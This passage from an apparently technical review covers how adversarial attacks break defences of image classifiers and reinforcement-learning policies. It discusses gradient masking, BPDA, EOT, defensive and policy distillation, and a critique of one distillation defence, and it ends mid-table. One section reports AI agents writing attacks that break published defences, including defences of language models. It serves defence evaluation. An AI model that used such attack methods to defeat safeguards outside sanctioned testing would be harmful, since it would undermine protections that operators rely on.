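Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so small changes do not alter the code and the gradient is zero. The proposers' own attack for such codes left the classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA cut accuracy to 1% with half that budget. The proposers also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the difference to the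 weak attack used in training, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages over the defence's random choices. This is expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation t to the input, the attacker follows

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁, …, t_k are k random samples of the transformation. The averaging matters because attacks such as PGD use only the sign of the gradient. If the true slope for some pixel is 1 and the defence's randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 5, a single sample has the wrong sign 42% of the time. The average of 25 samples has the wrong sign 16% of the time, and the average of 100 only 2%.

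Another of the nine defences randomly resized each image and padded its edges. The strongest attack its proposers tried reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image in all ten of ten trials.

When a defence's loop makes the computation very deep, the attack needs a change of variables. The attacker looks for a function h whose outputs the loop would leave unchanged, writes the image as x = h(z), and searches over z, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop. This worked only in theory against the one defence that partly survived, because its loop slightly altered even the images it should have left unchanged. BPDA, used instead, succeeded 45% of the time.

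Attacks that account for a defence's gradients and randomness are still effective. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences that need little computation, for AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. When the attacker did not know the defence, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% and added Gaussian noise kept it at 39.6%. Using BPDA against the compression reduced accuracy to 8.3%, and averaging over just two noise samples per step against the added noise reduced it to 12.1%. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews similar findings from 2025 on diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations. Its apparent robustness collapsed when attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness, even if the defence took a majority vote over several runs.

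### Fitting the attack to the defence

By 2020, most people who proposed defences knew about these remedies and tried to attack their own work, but they often missed the weakness. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was k-winners-take-all, in which each layer of the network keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values are among the largest, so the output jumps and the slope at any one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope by averaging over many nearby points, and PGD with these averaged gradients reduced accuracy to below 0.2%. Averaging smooths out the jumps and leaves the general direction in which the loss rises. It helps in EOT for much the same reason, although k-winners-take-all involves no randomness.

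A different defence gave each class a code word and assigned an image to the class whose code word best matched the network's output. Its published accuracy under attack was 57%, but attacking the logits directly, before the defence turned them into class probabilities, reduced this to under 5%. A similar change to the attack had broken defensive distillation three years earlier. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so running a fixed set of attacks, however strong, cannot establish that a defence works.

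### Warning signs

An attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget can do anything that a more limited attacker can. If the more limited attacker does better, the stronger attack is probably malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of this:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Random sampling within the budget finds misleading inputs that a gradient-based attack misses.
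- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An unlimited budget does not bring success on every image, although the attacker could then turn them all into the same grey square.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, add that an attack should also improve with more iterations. They studied networks trained with noisy gradients to protect the privacy of the training data. For some settings, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every image. Boenisch and colleagues traced this plateau to masked gradients, whereas an earlier study had taken it as evidence of robustness.

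*Measuring the False Sense of Security* gives examples of these signs. The figures below are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images that various networks classified correctly, with an attack budget of 8/255 per pixel. The gradient-free attack estimates slopes from the loss at random nearby points. AutoAttack is a widely used set of four attacks, one of which uses the rescaled logit margin described earlier.

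| Training method | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Gradient-free | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On FGSM images (budget 16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| On PGD images (budget 8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Jacobian regularization | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

The network trained on FGSM images became more accurate when FGSM attacked it, but PGD then fooled it every time. Jacobian regularization, a smoothing defence that penalises large derivatives of the logits during training, showed no obvious sign of gradient masking. Its robustness seems to be real but small. The network was 10% accurate under the strongest attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 34 points. Smoothing penalties can also mask gradients. TRADES, a popular method that penalises changes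 in a classifier's output near each training image, does so for some choices of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight, according to work that Talluri reviews.

Feature Scatter is a harder case to recognise. PGD did better than FGSM and about as well as the gradient-free attack, and with an unlimited budget it reduced accuracy to zero. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39%, nearly 30 points lower than PGD did. The clearest of the usual signs was that doubling PGD's budget lowered accuracy by only 6 points.

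### Passing the checklist is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not catch every case, but many later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that parametric noise injection was a counterexample. This defence adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during training how much to add. Its proposers had reported that it showed none of the signs.

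Popovic and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with and without the noise. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD, while one version with noise kept 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 samples of the noise, that version fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network easier to fool. The same reversal occurred in all sixteen noisy networks they tested, across two architectures and two budgets.

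The checklist probably missed this because it only compares attacks with one another. Noise in the gradient weakens both one-step and iterative attacks, and if it weakens them by similar amounts, their ranking doesn't change. Comparing the defended network with an undefended one, under an attack that allows for the noise, exposes the problem. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but caution that it may still miss some cases.

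### Attacks written by AI systems

Language models can now carry out some adaptive attacks, which used to require an expert's time and which Tramèr and colleagues wrote "cannot be automated". The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark tests whether a language model, given the code of a defence for image classifiers, can write a program that fools the defended classifier. It contains 51 implementations from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several AI agents and broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones.

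In an earlier version of the paper, the best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences running and made 22 of them differentiable. It then tried FGSM on 13 and extended the attack to PGD on 11. Carlini and colleagues report that the agent never found a fix when the attack failed because the defence had obfuscated its gradients. Testing a smoothing defence requires such a fix. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

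These results come from 2025 models and probably understate what current models can do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining and tuning those methods. The paper proposes such automated attacks as the minimum standard for testing any defence. Human experts still had an advantage in late 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) noted that they routinely broke language-model defences that had withstood automated attacks. None of these experiments involved learned controllers. But an attempt costs a few dollars, so it is hard to justify publishing a defence without having an AI system try to break it, even though a failed attempt is only weak evidence for the defence.

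### Tests for a reinforcement learning defence

For a policy, reward under attack takes the place of accuracy. One piece of advice for classifiers needs changing. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting, for each image, the one that did best. In a control task with random events, the lowest reward from several runs tends to be low even when the attacks do nothing, so this would exaggerate the damage. It is safer to average each attack over many episodes and report the lowest average. The following tests cover the failures described above:

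1. Attack the logits. The attacker should use the margin between logits, or divide the logits by various constants before applying softmax. A policy that outputs a continuous action, such as a force, has no logits, but it often squeezes its output into the permitted range with a function like tanh. That function flattens near its limits much as softmax does, so the attack should use the values from before the squeezing.

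2. Average over the defence's noise. The number of samples should grow until adding more no longer lowers the reward. Talluri suggests at least 50. Averaging over small random shifts of the observation is also worth trying on a policy without noise, in case its output is jagged like that of k-winners-take-all.

3. Transfer perturbations from an undefended policy trained on the same task. If these do more damage than a direct attack, the defended policy is masking its gradients. If they do less, little follows, because the two policies may have learned to solve the task in different ways.

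4. Search without gradients. When the observation is only a few numbers, the search can be almost exhaustive. Trying 21 values for each of the pendulum's four readings gives 194,481 candidates per state, which is manageable for a small network. Policies that take images need random sampling or estimated slopes.

5. Train learned attackers. The usual versions of the preceding attacks pick each perturbation for its immediate effect, whereas a learned attacker can plan over the whole episode and doesn't need the victim's gradients. Its training can also fail, so testers should train several with different settings and random starts, and report the most damaging.

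6. Raise the budget until the policy fails. An attacker with an unlimited budget can show the policy any observation at all, such as a recorded one that makes it push the pendulum the wrong way. The reward from replaying such recordings is a useful reference point, and finding it takes no gradients. It need not be near zero, since a policy that ignores its observations loses nothing at any budget. If a gradient-based attack with an unlimited budget leaves the policy with more reward than the recordings do, the attack is failing, and its results at small budgets are unreliable too.

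## Carrying distillation over from classifiers to policies

Surveys of security in reinforcement learning list defensive distillation as a defence for learned controllers. The work they cite is mostly about policy distillation, in which a student policy learns to reproduce a teacher policy's outputs. Both methods date from 2015, and both pass a network's outputs through a softmax with a temperature. But policy distillation was designed to produce networks that were smaller or could play several games, and it uses the temperature to sharpen the teacher's outputs, whereas defensive distillation uses it to soften them.

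### How policy distillation works

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) used deep Q-networks trained on Atari games as teachers. These networks estimate the future reward of each action, called its Q-value. The teacher played the game, choosing a random action 5% of the time to reach a wider range of situations. A memory held up to ten hours of play (540,000 steps), storing each observation with the teacher's Q-values for it. After each new hour of play, the student trained on 10,000 small batches from the memory. Each student learned from 500 hours of play, less than half as much as its teacher, and never used the game's rewards.

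Rusu and colleagues compared three losses. One penalises the squared error between the student's outputs and the teacher's Q-values. Another uses only the teacher's best action as a label, as in ordinary classification. The third turns the Q-values into probabilities and penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

L = Σₐ pₐ · ln( pₐ / π_S(a | s) ), with p = softmax(q/T).

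Here q stands for the teacher's Q-values in state s, and π_S for the student's probabilities, which come from a softmax at temperature 1. With students of the same architecture as their teachers, the scores were as follows:

| Game | Teacher | Squared error | Best action only | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 102.9 | 235.9 | 287.8 |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 26.7 |
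| Pong | 16.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Q*bert | 4589.8 | 5607.3 | 6773.5 | 7112.8 |

Each test game began from a position that a human expert had reached, so a student could not do well just by repeating memorised moves. The squared error did worst because two Q-values can be almost equal, and a small error in either one then barely affects the loss but can change which action the policy takes.

The KL loss also worked for much smaller students. The teachers had about 1.7 million parameters, and students with 428,000, 113,000 and 62,000 parameters averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of their teachers' scores over ten games. The students did much worse in some games. In Space Invaders, for example, the largest of the three reached only 79% of its teacher's score and the smallest only 21%. A single student four times the size of a teacher learned all ten games and averaged 89% of the teachers' scores.

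Distillation is still useful for merging several policies into one and for compressing a controller, since a small network is easier to run on cheap hardware. *xApp Distillation* (2024) applies the method to mobile phone networks, where separately trained control programs may issue conflicting commands. One student learns from their Q-values and replaces them. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) combines distillation with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The student learns from rewards as well as from the teacher, and may outperform it. The experiments include tasks with continuous actions, such as forces. Both papers use distillation to make controllers better or simpler to run, not to resist attack.

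### A temperature below 1

Rusu and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between actions, so it sharpens the targets, whereas defensive distillation softens them.

A trained classifier used as a teacher usually assigns nearly all its probability to one class, and softening its probabilities reveals its ranking of the other classes. A teacher's Q-values instead estimate future reward, and they are often nearly equal because the Atari player acts 15 times a second and can usually correct a poor action a moment later with little loss of reward.

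Suppose the Q-values of three actions are 1.05, 1.03 and 1.00. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.341, 0.334 and 0.324, which hardly favour any action. At 0.01, they are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. At 100, they differ by less than 0.0002, and a student would have almost nothing to learn from. The right temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, a temperature of 0.1 would give the same targets as 0.01 does here.

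The temperature of 0.01 is low, but it should enlarge the student's logits much as defensive distillation enlarges a classifier's. Rusu and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their loss. The student's softmax runs at temperature 1, so to match softmax(q/0.01) its logits must equal 100q, plus any constant. A difference of 0.02 between two Q-values becomes a difference of only 2 between logits, which leaves the gradient usable. But if one action's Q-value exceeds every other by more than about 1, the logits differ by more than 100, and the gradient of the usual untargeted loss vanishes in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker who computed FGSM from the student's probabilities could therefore fail in the states where a wrong action reduces the expected return most.

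Whether a high distillation temperature inflates a policy's logits depends on how the teacher learned. Applying the original defensive recipe to a deep Q-network would not inflate them. A student trained at temperature 100, on targets also computed at 100, matches those targets when its logits equal the teacher's Q-values plus a constant, and the temperature does not enlarge the Q-values because they estimate actual rewards. A teacher that learns action probabilities directly through a softmax at temperature 100 should produce inflated logits. To favour one action clearly during training, it would need gaps between logits 100 times as wide as at temperature 1, and its student would copy them.

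### What the surveys claim and what the papers tested

The other paper that surveys often cite is *Distilling Policy Distillation*, by Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019). Three surveys connect both it and the work of Rusu and colleagues with defensive distillation: *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the 2024 survey by Schott and colleagues, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

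| Survey | On Rusu and colleagues | On Czarnecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenges and Countermeasures* | Effective against "generic adversarial attacks" | Could help to make policies robust, but perhaps not alone |
| Schott and colleagues | An application of defensive distillation | An application of defensive distillation |
| *Enhancing Security* | Effective against gradient-based attacks and overfitting | Effective against generic attacks; also an analysis of the limits of defensive distillation |

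Neither paper tested a policy under an observation attack. Rusu and colleagues measured scores in ordinary play and did not mention robustness to attack. Yet the 2020 survey describes their smaller students as "proved to be more stable and robust to adversarial noise and attacks". Its explanation is that a smaller network has fewer parameters to attack, but an observation attack doesn't alter any parameters. The word "stable" may come from another experiment by Rusu and colleagues, in which a student copied the best version so far of a teacher that was still learning. The student's score fluctuated less than the teacher's during training, but this doesn't directly show how the student would perform under attack.

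Czarnecki and colleagues studied how fast and how faithfully a student learns, mainly using 1,000 randomly generated mazes on a 20 × 20 grid. The policies were tables with separate entries for each observation instead of neural networks, so the question of smoothness between neighbouring observations did not arise. The student needed about a third as many training steps to match the teacher's performance when it chose the actions during training as when the teacher chose them. A nearly deterministic teacher visits few states, and a student that only watches it never learns what the teacher would do in the others. The advantage shrank when a higher temperature made the teacher act more randomly.

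This finding could matter for robustness, since an attack also drives a controller into states that its teacher rarely visited, but Czarnecki and colleagues did not test that. The "adversarial teacher" in their paper is only a teacher that tries to earn as little reward as possible, and students that copied it failed.

The 2025 survey nevertheless credits them with showing that defensive distillation's offline training adapts poorly to changing attacks, that the defence relies on prior assumptions about the attack, and that smoothing cannot correct errors that accumulate over an episode. The last point is plausible, but none of these findings is in the paper.

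The 2020 survey's suggestion that policies could gain robustness from the loss Czarnecki and colleagues recommend is also doubtful. Part of that loss is the cross-entropy

−Σₐ π_S(a | s) · ln π_T(a | s),

where π_T is the teacher's policy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this term is smallest when the student gives all its probability to the teacher's most likely action. A softmax can only approach that point by pushing its logits ever further apart, which is what made distilled classifiers look robust to weak attacks. The loss may still be a good way to transfer a policy, but it is a poor candidate for a defence.

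All three surveys correctly warn that defensive distillation is insufficient or remains open to attack. But their readers could easily conclude that someone had tested it on learned policies and found at least some protection.

### The missing test

A literature search found no direct test of temperature-based defensive distillation on a reinforcement learning controller, under either adaptive or standard attacks. The papers that seemed likely to include such a test did not, though one may exist elsewhere.

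The 2025 survey cites *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) for the extension to reinforcement learning. The defended networks in that paper help run a mobile phone network, but they are classifiers that read radio spectrograms or performance measurements, and the experiments report accuracy rather than reward. The training method also differs from the original, because the teacher trains at a high temperature and the student at a very low one, so the student would not need large logits to match the soft targets.

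The closest experiment is in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which compares teacher and student policies for Atari games under PGD. The students withstood the attacks much better than their teachers, but their training used a loss designed for robustness, so the result cannot show the effect of temperature alone.

The missing experiment could be a fairly simple repeat of Carlini and Wagner's temperature experiment, using policies trained through a softmax and attacking each one first through its probabilities and then through its logits. If only the first attack weakened as the temperature rose, the apparent protection would again come from gradient masking.

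### What larger logits would do to a policy

Until someone runs that experiment, we can only argue by analogy from the classifier results, and the conclusion depends on how the policy turns its outputs into actions.

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest logit. Multiplying all its logits by 100 does not change which is highest, so the policy responds to every observation, true or perturbed, as it did before. Its clean reward and its reward under the strongest attack stay the same. Scaling changes only the gradient an attacker computes through the softmax. Any apparent gain in robustness from scaling alone would therefore be false, and an attack on the logits would remove it.

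Many policies instead sample actions according to their probabilities, so the scale of the logits matters. Suppose there are two actions and the preferred one's logit is higher by 1, which gives it a probability of 0.73. The table shows what happens when a perturbation reduces this lead to 0.2 or reverses it to −0.2, both for the original logits and for logits 100 times as large.

| Lead after the perturbation | Preferred action's probability, original logits | Preferred action's probability, logits × 100 |
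|---|---|---|
| 1 (no attack) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The smaller perturbation does not affect the enlarged policy, but the larger one reverses its choice completely. The enlarged policy could therefore collect more reward under attack than the original when the attack budget is too small to change which action ranks first, and less when the budget is large enough. The gain would come from removing the randomness, which making the original policy greedy would also do, without a teacher or a temperature. A fair test should therefore compare the distilled policy with a greedy version of the undefended one.

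Removing randomness can also do harm. In the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that withstood the attack did so by giving both actions equal probability. Scaling up the logits preserves this balance only if they are exactly equal, which they rarely would be in a trained network. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to about 0.98 and 0.02.

Policies with continuous actions usually have no softmax, so temperature has no direct counterpart. Papernot and McDaniel note that distillation requires a model whose output is a probability distribution with a definable temperature. Some continuous policies do output a distribution, typically a normal distribution over forces. The nearest equivalent of raising the temperature to T would be to multiply its standard deviation by √T. The mean would stay the same, so a controller that applies the mean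 force would behave as before.

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) adapts defensive distillation to driving networks that output a number instead of a class. The student learns from the outputs of the teacher's fully connected layers instead of class probabilities. Without a softmax, this amounts to ordinary imitation, so there is little reason to expect it to affect gradients as the original defence does.

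A continuous policy that bounds its output with tanh can still have gradients too small for an attack to use. For example, a pendulum controller might compute a number u and apply a force of 3 · tanh(u) newtons. The slope of the force with respect to u is 3 at u = 0, but only about 0.00000002 at u = 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so software that computes the slope as 3 · (1 − tanh²(u)) gets zero. A gradient attack on the force then has no direction to follow, even if a permitted perturbation could bring u down to −10 and reverse the force. An attack can avoid this problem by targeting u instead of the force.

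Large values of u provide some protection, because a perturbation that only lowers u from 10 to 8 has almost no effect on the force. But scaling u up to get this protection worsens a continuous controller's ordinary behaviour, unlike a greedy policy's. At u = 0.5 the cart receives a push of about 1.4 newtons, and multiplying u by 100 would raise the push to the full 3 newtons. The scaled controller would push at full strength almost all the time, even when the pole needed only a slight correction.

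## Distillation with a wide action gap and small gradients

The closest existing experiment to a test of defensive distillation on policies, mentioned above, used a method that never shows the student an attack. The student copies its teacher's choices with a loss meant to make those choices hard to overturn. Qu, Gupta and colleagues introduced the method in *Defending Adversarial Attacks without Adversarial Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which they retitled *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* in a December 2020 revision and published in a journal in 2023. "Adversary-agnostic" means that the training doesn't depend on any particular attack. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, takes longer and may protect only against the attack used in training.

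### The prescription gap

The student gives each action a a probability π(s, a) and takes the most probable one. Let a* be the action the teacher would choose in the true state s. The prescription gap is the student's preference for a* over some other action:

G(s) = π(s, a*) − π(s, a).

An attack changes the student's choice only if it makes this gap negative for at least one action a. If every gap stays positive under every permitted perturbation δ, the attacker cannot change the action, and the bound on lost value described earlier is zero.

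Checking every δ would amount to attacking the student, which Qu and colleagues wanted to avoid. They used a first-order Taylor expansion instead, which treats the student's output as a straight line near s:

π(s + δ, a) = π(s, a) + δ · ∇ₛπ(s, a) + ω_a.

The truncation error ω_a is whatever the straight line misses. Subtracting the expansion for a from the one for a*, and assuming that the two truncation errors cancel, gives the narrowest gap an attacker can reach:

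min G(s + δ) = G(s) + min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of δ · ∇ₛG(s).

A student should therefore be hard to fool at s if its action gap there is wide and the gap's gradient is small. We can measure both during training without generating an attack.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the last term is −ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. With ε = 1/255, a gap of 0.4 stays positive as long as that sum is below 102. The method penalises the gradient's ℓ2 length instead. On an Atari observation of 28,224 numbers, the sum can be up to 168 times the ℓ2 length, so the gap is guaranteed to stay positive only if the ℓ2 length is below about 0.6 and the linear approximation is accurate.

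### The loss

The part of the loss that widens the gap is

L_gap = −p^η · H, with H = −Σ q_a ln q_a and q_a = π(s, a)/(1 − p).

Here p is the probability of the teacher's action, and the sum runs over all the other actions. The q_a are their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, and H is the entropy of the q_a, which is largest when they are all equal. Minimising the loss therefore raises p and spreads the remaining probability evenly. The exponent η, which Qu and colleagues set to 1/3, sets the balance between these two effects.

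The other part is the length of the gradient of L_gap with respect to the observation:

L = L_gap + β · ‖∂L_gap/∂s‖.

This second term is a Jacobian regularizer like the one described earlier for classifiers, except that it penalizes the gradient of the loss instead of the derivatives of the logits.

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the first part. For a given probability p of the chosen action, minimising L_gap makes the gap as wide as possible. If there are six actions and p is 0.5, the other five share the remaining 0.5, so the most likely of them has a probability of at least 0.1 and the gap is at most 0.4. The gap reaches 0.4 when all five have a probability of exactly 0.1, which is also when H is largest. For any p, the widest gap with six actions is (6p − 1)/5, which is positive whenever p exceeds 1/6.

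The theorem is correct, but it compares only students with the same p. When p varies, a lower loss need not mean a wider gap, as these three possible outputs show:

| Teacher's action | Other five actions | L_gap | Gap to the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 each | −1.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 each | −0.75 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.05, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | −0.67 | 0.85 |

The last output has by far the widest gap but the worst loss. The middle output has a better loss, even though it would make the student take the wrong action. This ranking matters little if training gets close to the lowest possible loss, −1.61, because p is then close to 1 and the gap is wide.

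Qu and colleagues found much wider action gaps in their students than in the teachers in all five games they tried. Part of that difference may come from the scale of the Q-values. The comparison probably passed the teachers' nearly equal Q-values through an ordinary softmax, which would have made their gaps narrow however robust the teachers were.

### What the proofs assume away

Assuming that truncation errors cancel amounts to assuming that the student's probabilities are exactly linear in the observation throughout the attacker's budget. The gap between a* and every other action must stay positive, so the errors must cancel in each gap, which requires every action to have the same error. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the errors add up to zero, and if they are also equal, each one must be zero.

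Theorem 1 doesn't need this assumption because it covers only the unperturbed state. Theorem 2, on robustness, needs a similar one. Its conclusion is that a student with a low loss and a small gradient keeps a low loss under attack, and the proof relies on expanding L_gap in the same way and treating the truncation error as negligible.

A softmax with large logits shows how badly a linear estimate of the action gap can fail. Suppose only two actions matter, and a perturbation of size δ in some direction reduces the chosen action's lead in logits to 100 − 500δ. At δ = 0, the gap between the two probabilities is 1 to more than 40 decimal places, and its slope has magnitude below 10⁻⁴⁰. Linear extrapolation therefore still gives a gap of 1 at δ = 0.25. But the lead there is −25, so the real gap is almost exactly −1. The error is almost exactly 2, the largest possible for a gap that lies between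 −1 and 1.

The loss does not rule out students of this kind, and in most states it favours them. If the other actions are equally likely, the derivative of L_gap with respect to the chosen action's logit is

−η · p^η · (1 − p) · H,

which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. A student can therefore satisfy the gradient penalty by making its logits respond less to the observation, which is real smoothness, or by making p so close to 1 that the softmax hides the response. For example, a lead of 5 over each of five equal rivals gives p = 0.967. Multiplying all the logits by ten reduces 1 − p from 0.033 to about 10⁻²¹. The penalty becomes roughly 10¹⁸ times smaller, L_gap improves too, and the action the student takes in each state, attacked or not, stays the same. Inflation raises the penalty only in states where two actions are nearly tied, so the penalty restrains it somewhat.

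### The experiment

For each of five Atari games, Qu and colleagues trained a teacher with Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, and recorded 100,000 observations, each paired with the teacher's output. They trained the student on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for checking. The student used an older and simpler architecture than its teacher.

In the first version of the paper, Qu and colleagues attack the student with untargeted PGD of 4, 10 or 20 steps and average the reward over 15 episodes. The teacher's rewards below are calculated from the percentages they report.

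| Game | Teacher, no attack | Student, no attack | PGD, 4 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 ± 0.3 | 32.6 ± 2.2 | 30.6 ± 1.5 | 31.5 ± 1.5 |
| Bank Heist | 1,603 | 1,615 ± 13 | 1,607 ± 24 | 1,614 ± 17 | 1,615 ± 10 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 ± 0 | 20.3 ± 0.8 | 20.3 ± 0.7 | 20.1 ± 0.9 |
| Boxing | 94.9 | 71.6 ± 9.3 | 70.2 ± 8.5 | 72.4 ± 8.4 | 70.2 ± 8.5 |
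| Road Runner | 41,460 | 16,013 ± 1,832 | 16,120 ± 4,666 | 15,953 ± 2,834 | 14,160 ± 3,092 |

The attacks barely reduced the students' rewards but sharply reduced their teachers'. In Freeway, every attack cut the teacher's reward to 0. Even without an attacker, though, the student earned a quarter less than its teacher in Boxing and 61% less in Road Runner.

The paper compares the students with two policies from earlier work: RS-DQN, a distilled policy trained on attacked observations, and SA-DQN, the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with a sensitivity penalty. The figures for both come from their own papers, and the policies differ greatly in skill. In Bank Heist, for instance, RS-DQN earned only 239 without an attack. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of its own clean reward that each policy kept:

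| Game | Student, 4 steps | RS-DQN, 4 steps | Student, 10 steps | SA-DQN, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Bank Heist | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Pong | 97% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Boxing | 98% | 63% | 101% | not reported |
| Road Runner | 101% | 48% | 100% | 101% |

By this measure the students did much better than RS-DQN and about as well as SA-DQN.

The December 2020 revision uses a stronger attack, PGD, with 10 or 50 steps and ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255 and 3/255. It also adds FGSM and the saliency-map attack JSMA, without stating their budgets. The teachers' rewards again collapsed under PGD, falling to nearly 0 in Freeway and Road Runner and to −21 in Pong. The students kept at least 100% of their clean reward in all five games under PGD with 10 steps at 1/255. Even at 3/255, the Bank Heist student earned 1622.0 ± 35.0, compared with 1617.4 ± 34.8 under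 no attack.

The revised paper also reports that the method took 27% as long to train as adversarial training with 20-step PGD, which is a real advantage if the method is actually robust.

### Robust students or a weak attack

The attacks are designed to lower reward, so the rewards above 100% are presumably noise. In Road Runner, the error bars are far wider than any difference between the clean reward and the reward under 4 or 10 attack steps. The results do show that these attacks barely changed how well the students played, but this could be because the students were robust or because the attacks failed to find the harmful observations.

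The first explanation is plausible. The budgets are small, SA-DQN withstood similar attacks, and penalising gradients has produced real robustness in image classifiers. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with such a penalty and attacked them in four ways, one of which uses no gradients. With the most successful attack used on each image, the error rate at a budget of 2/255 was 18.5%, compared with 70.8% for an undefended network. The penalty raised the error on unaltered images from 4.4% to 9.0%.

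The attacks on the students also had some effect. Ten PGD steps lowered the Freeway student's score by about 2 points, more than chance would easily explain.

But the attack had several weaknesses against this defence. It followed the gradient of the cross-entropy between the student's softmax output and the teacher's action, the same kind of loss whose gradient vanished in distilled classifiers. Qu and colleagues present small gradients as a benefit, writing that a small Jacobian leaves an attacker with "weaker gradient information". If an attack uses only the gradient's sign, a small gradient will stop it only when the arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero or the gradient points in an unhelpful direction, because 0.000001 has the same sign as 1.

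*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows that attacks using cross-entropy loss can make a classifier look far more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under an improved version of PGD that used cross-entropy, only four points below its accuracy without an attack, but fell to zero when the same search used the margin between logits. For another classifier, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective. Removing the limit on perturbation size does not necessarily fix the attack. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative attack on cross-entropy that could change every pixel to any value still left a ballot-reading network with 16% accuracy.

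Adding steps was also a weaker test than it seems, because the first version of the paper sets the size of each step to ε/K, where K is the number of steps. Twenty steps therefore can't move a pixel further than four can, and a pixel whose gradient changes sign along the way never reaches the limit ε. The Boxing results for 4 and 20 steps have the same mean and spread to two decimal places. Either the two attacks led to the same episodes or someone copied a row by mistake.

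Finally, the search began at the true observation, which is exactly where training had made the gradient small. An earlier experiment on image classifiers suggests how much this could matter. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, trained networks on a loss of almost the same form as L_gap, also with an exponent of 1/3, but without the gradient penalty. Qu and colleagues do not cite this work. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the new loss gave these accuracies under three iterative attacks:

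| Attack | Steps | Ordinary training | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10 | 0.01% | 33.45% |
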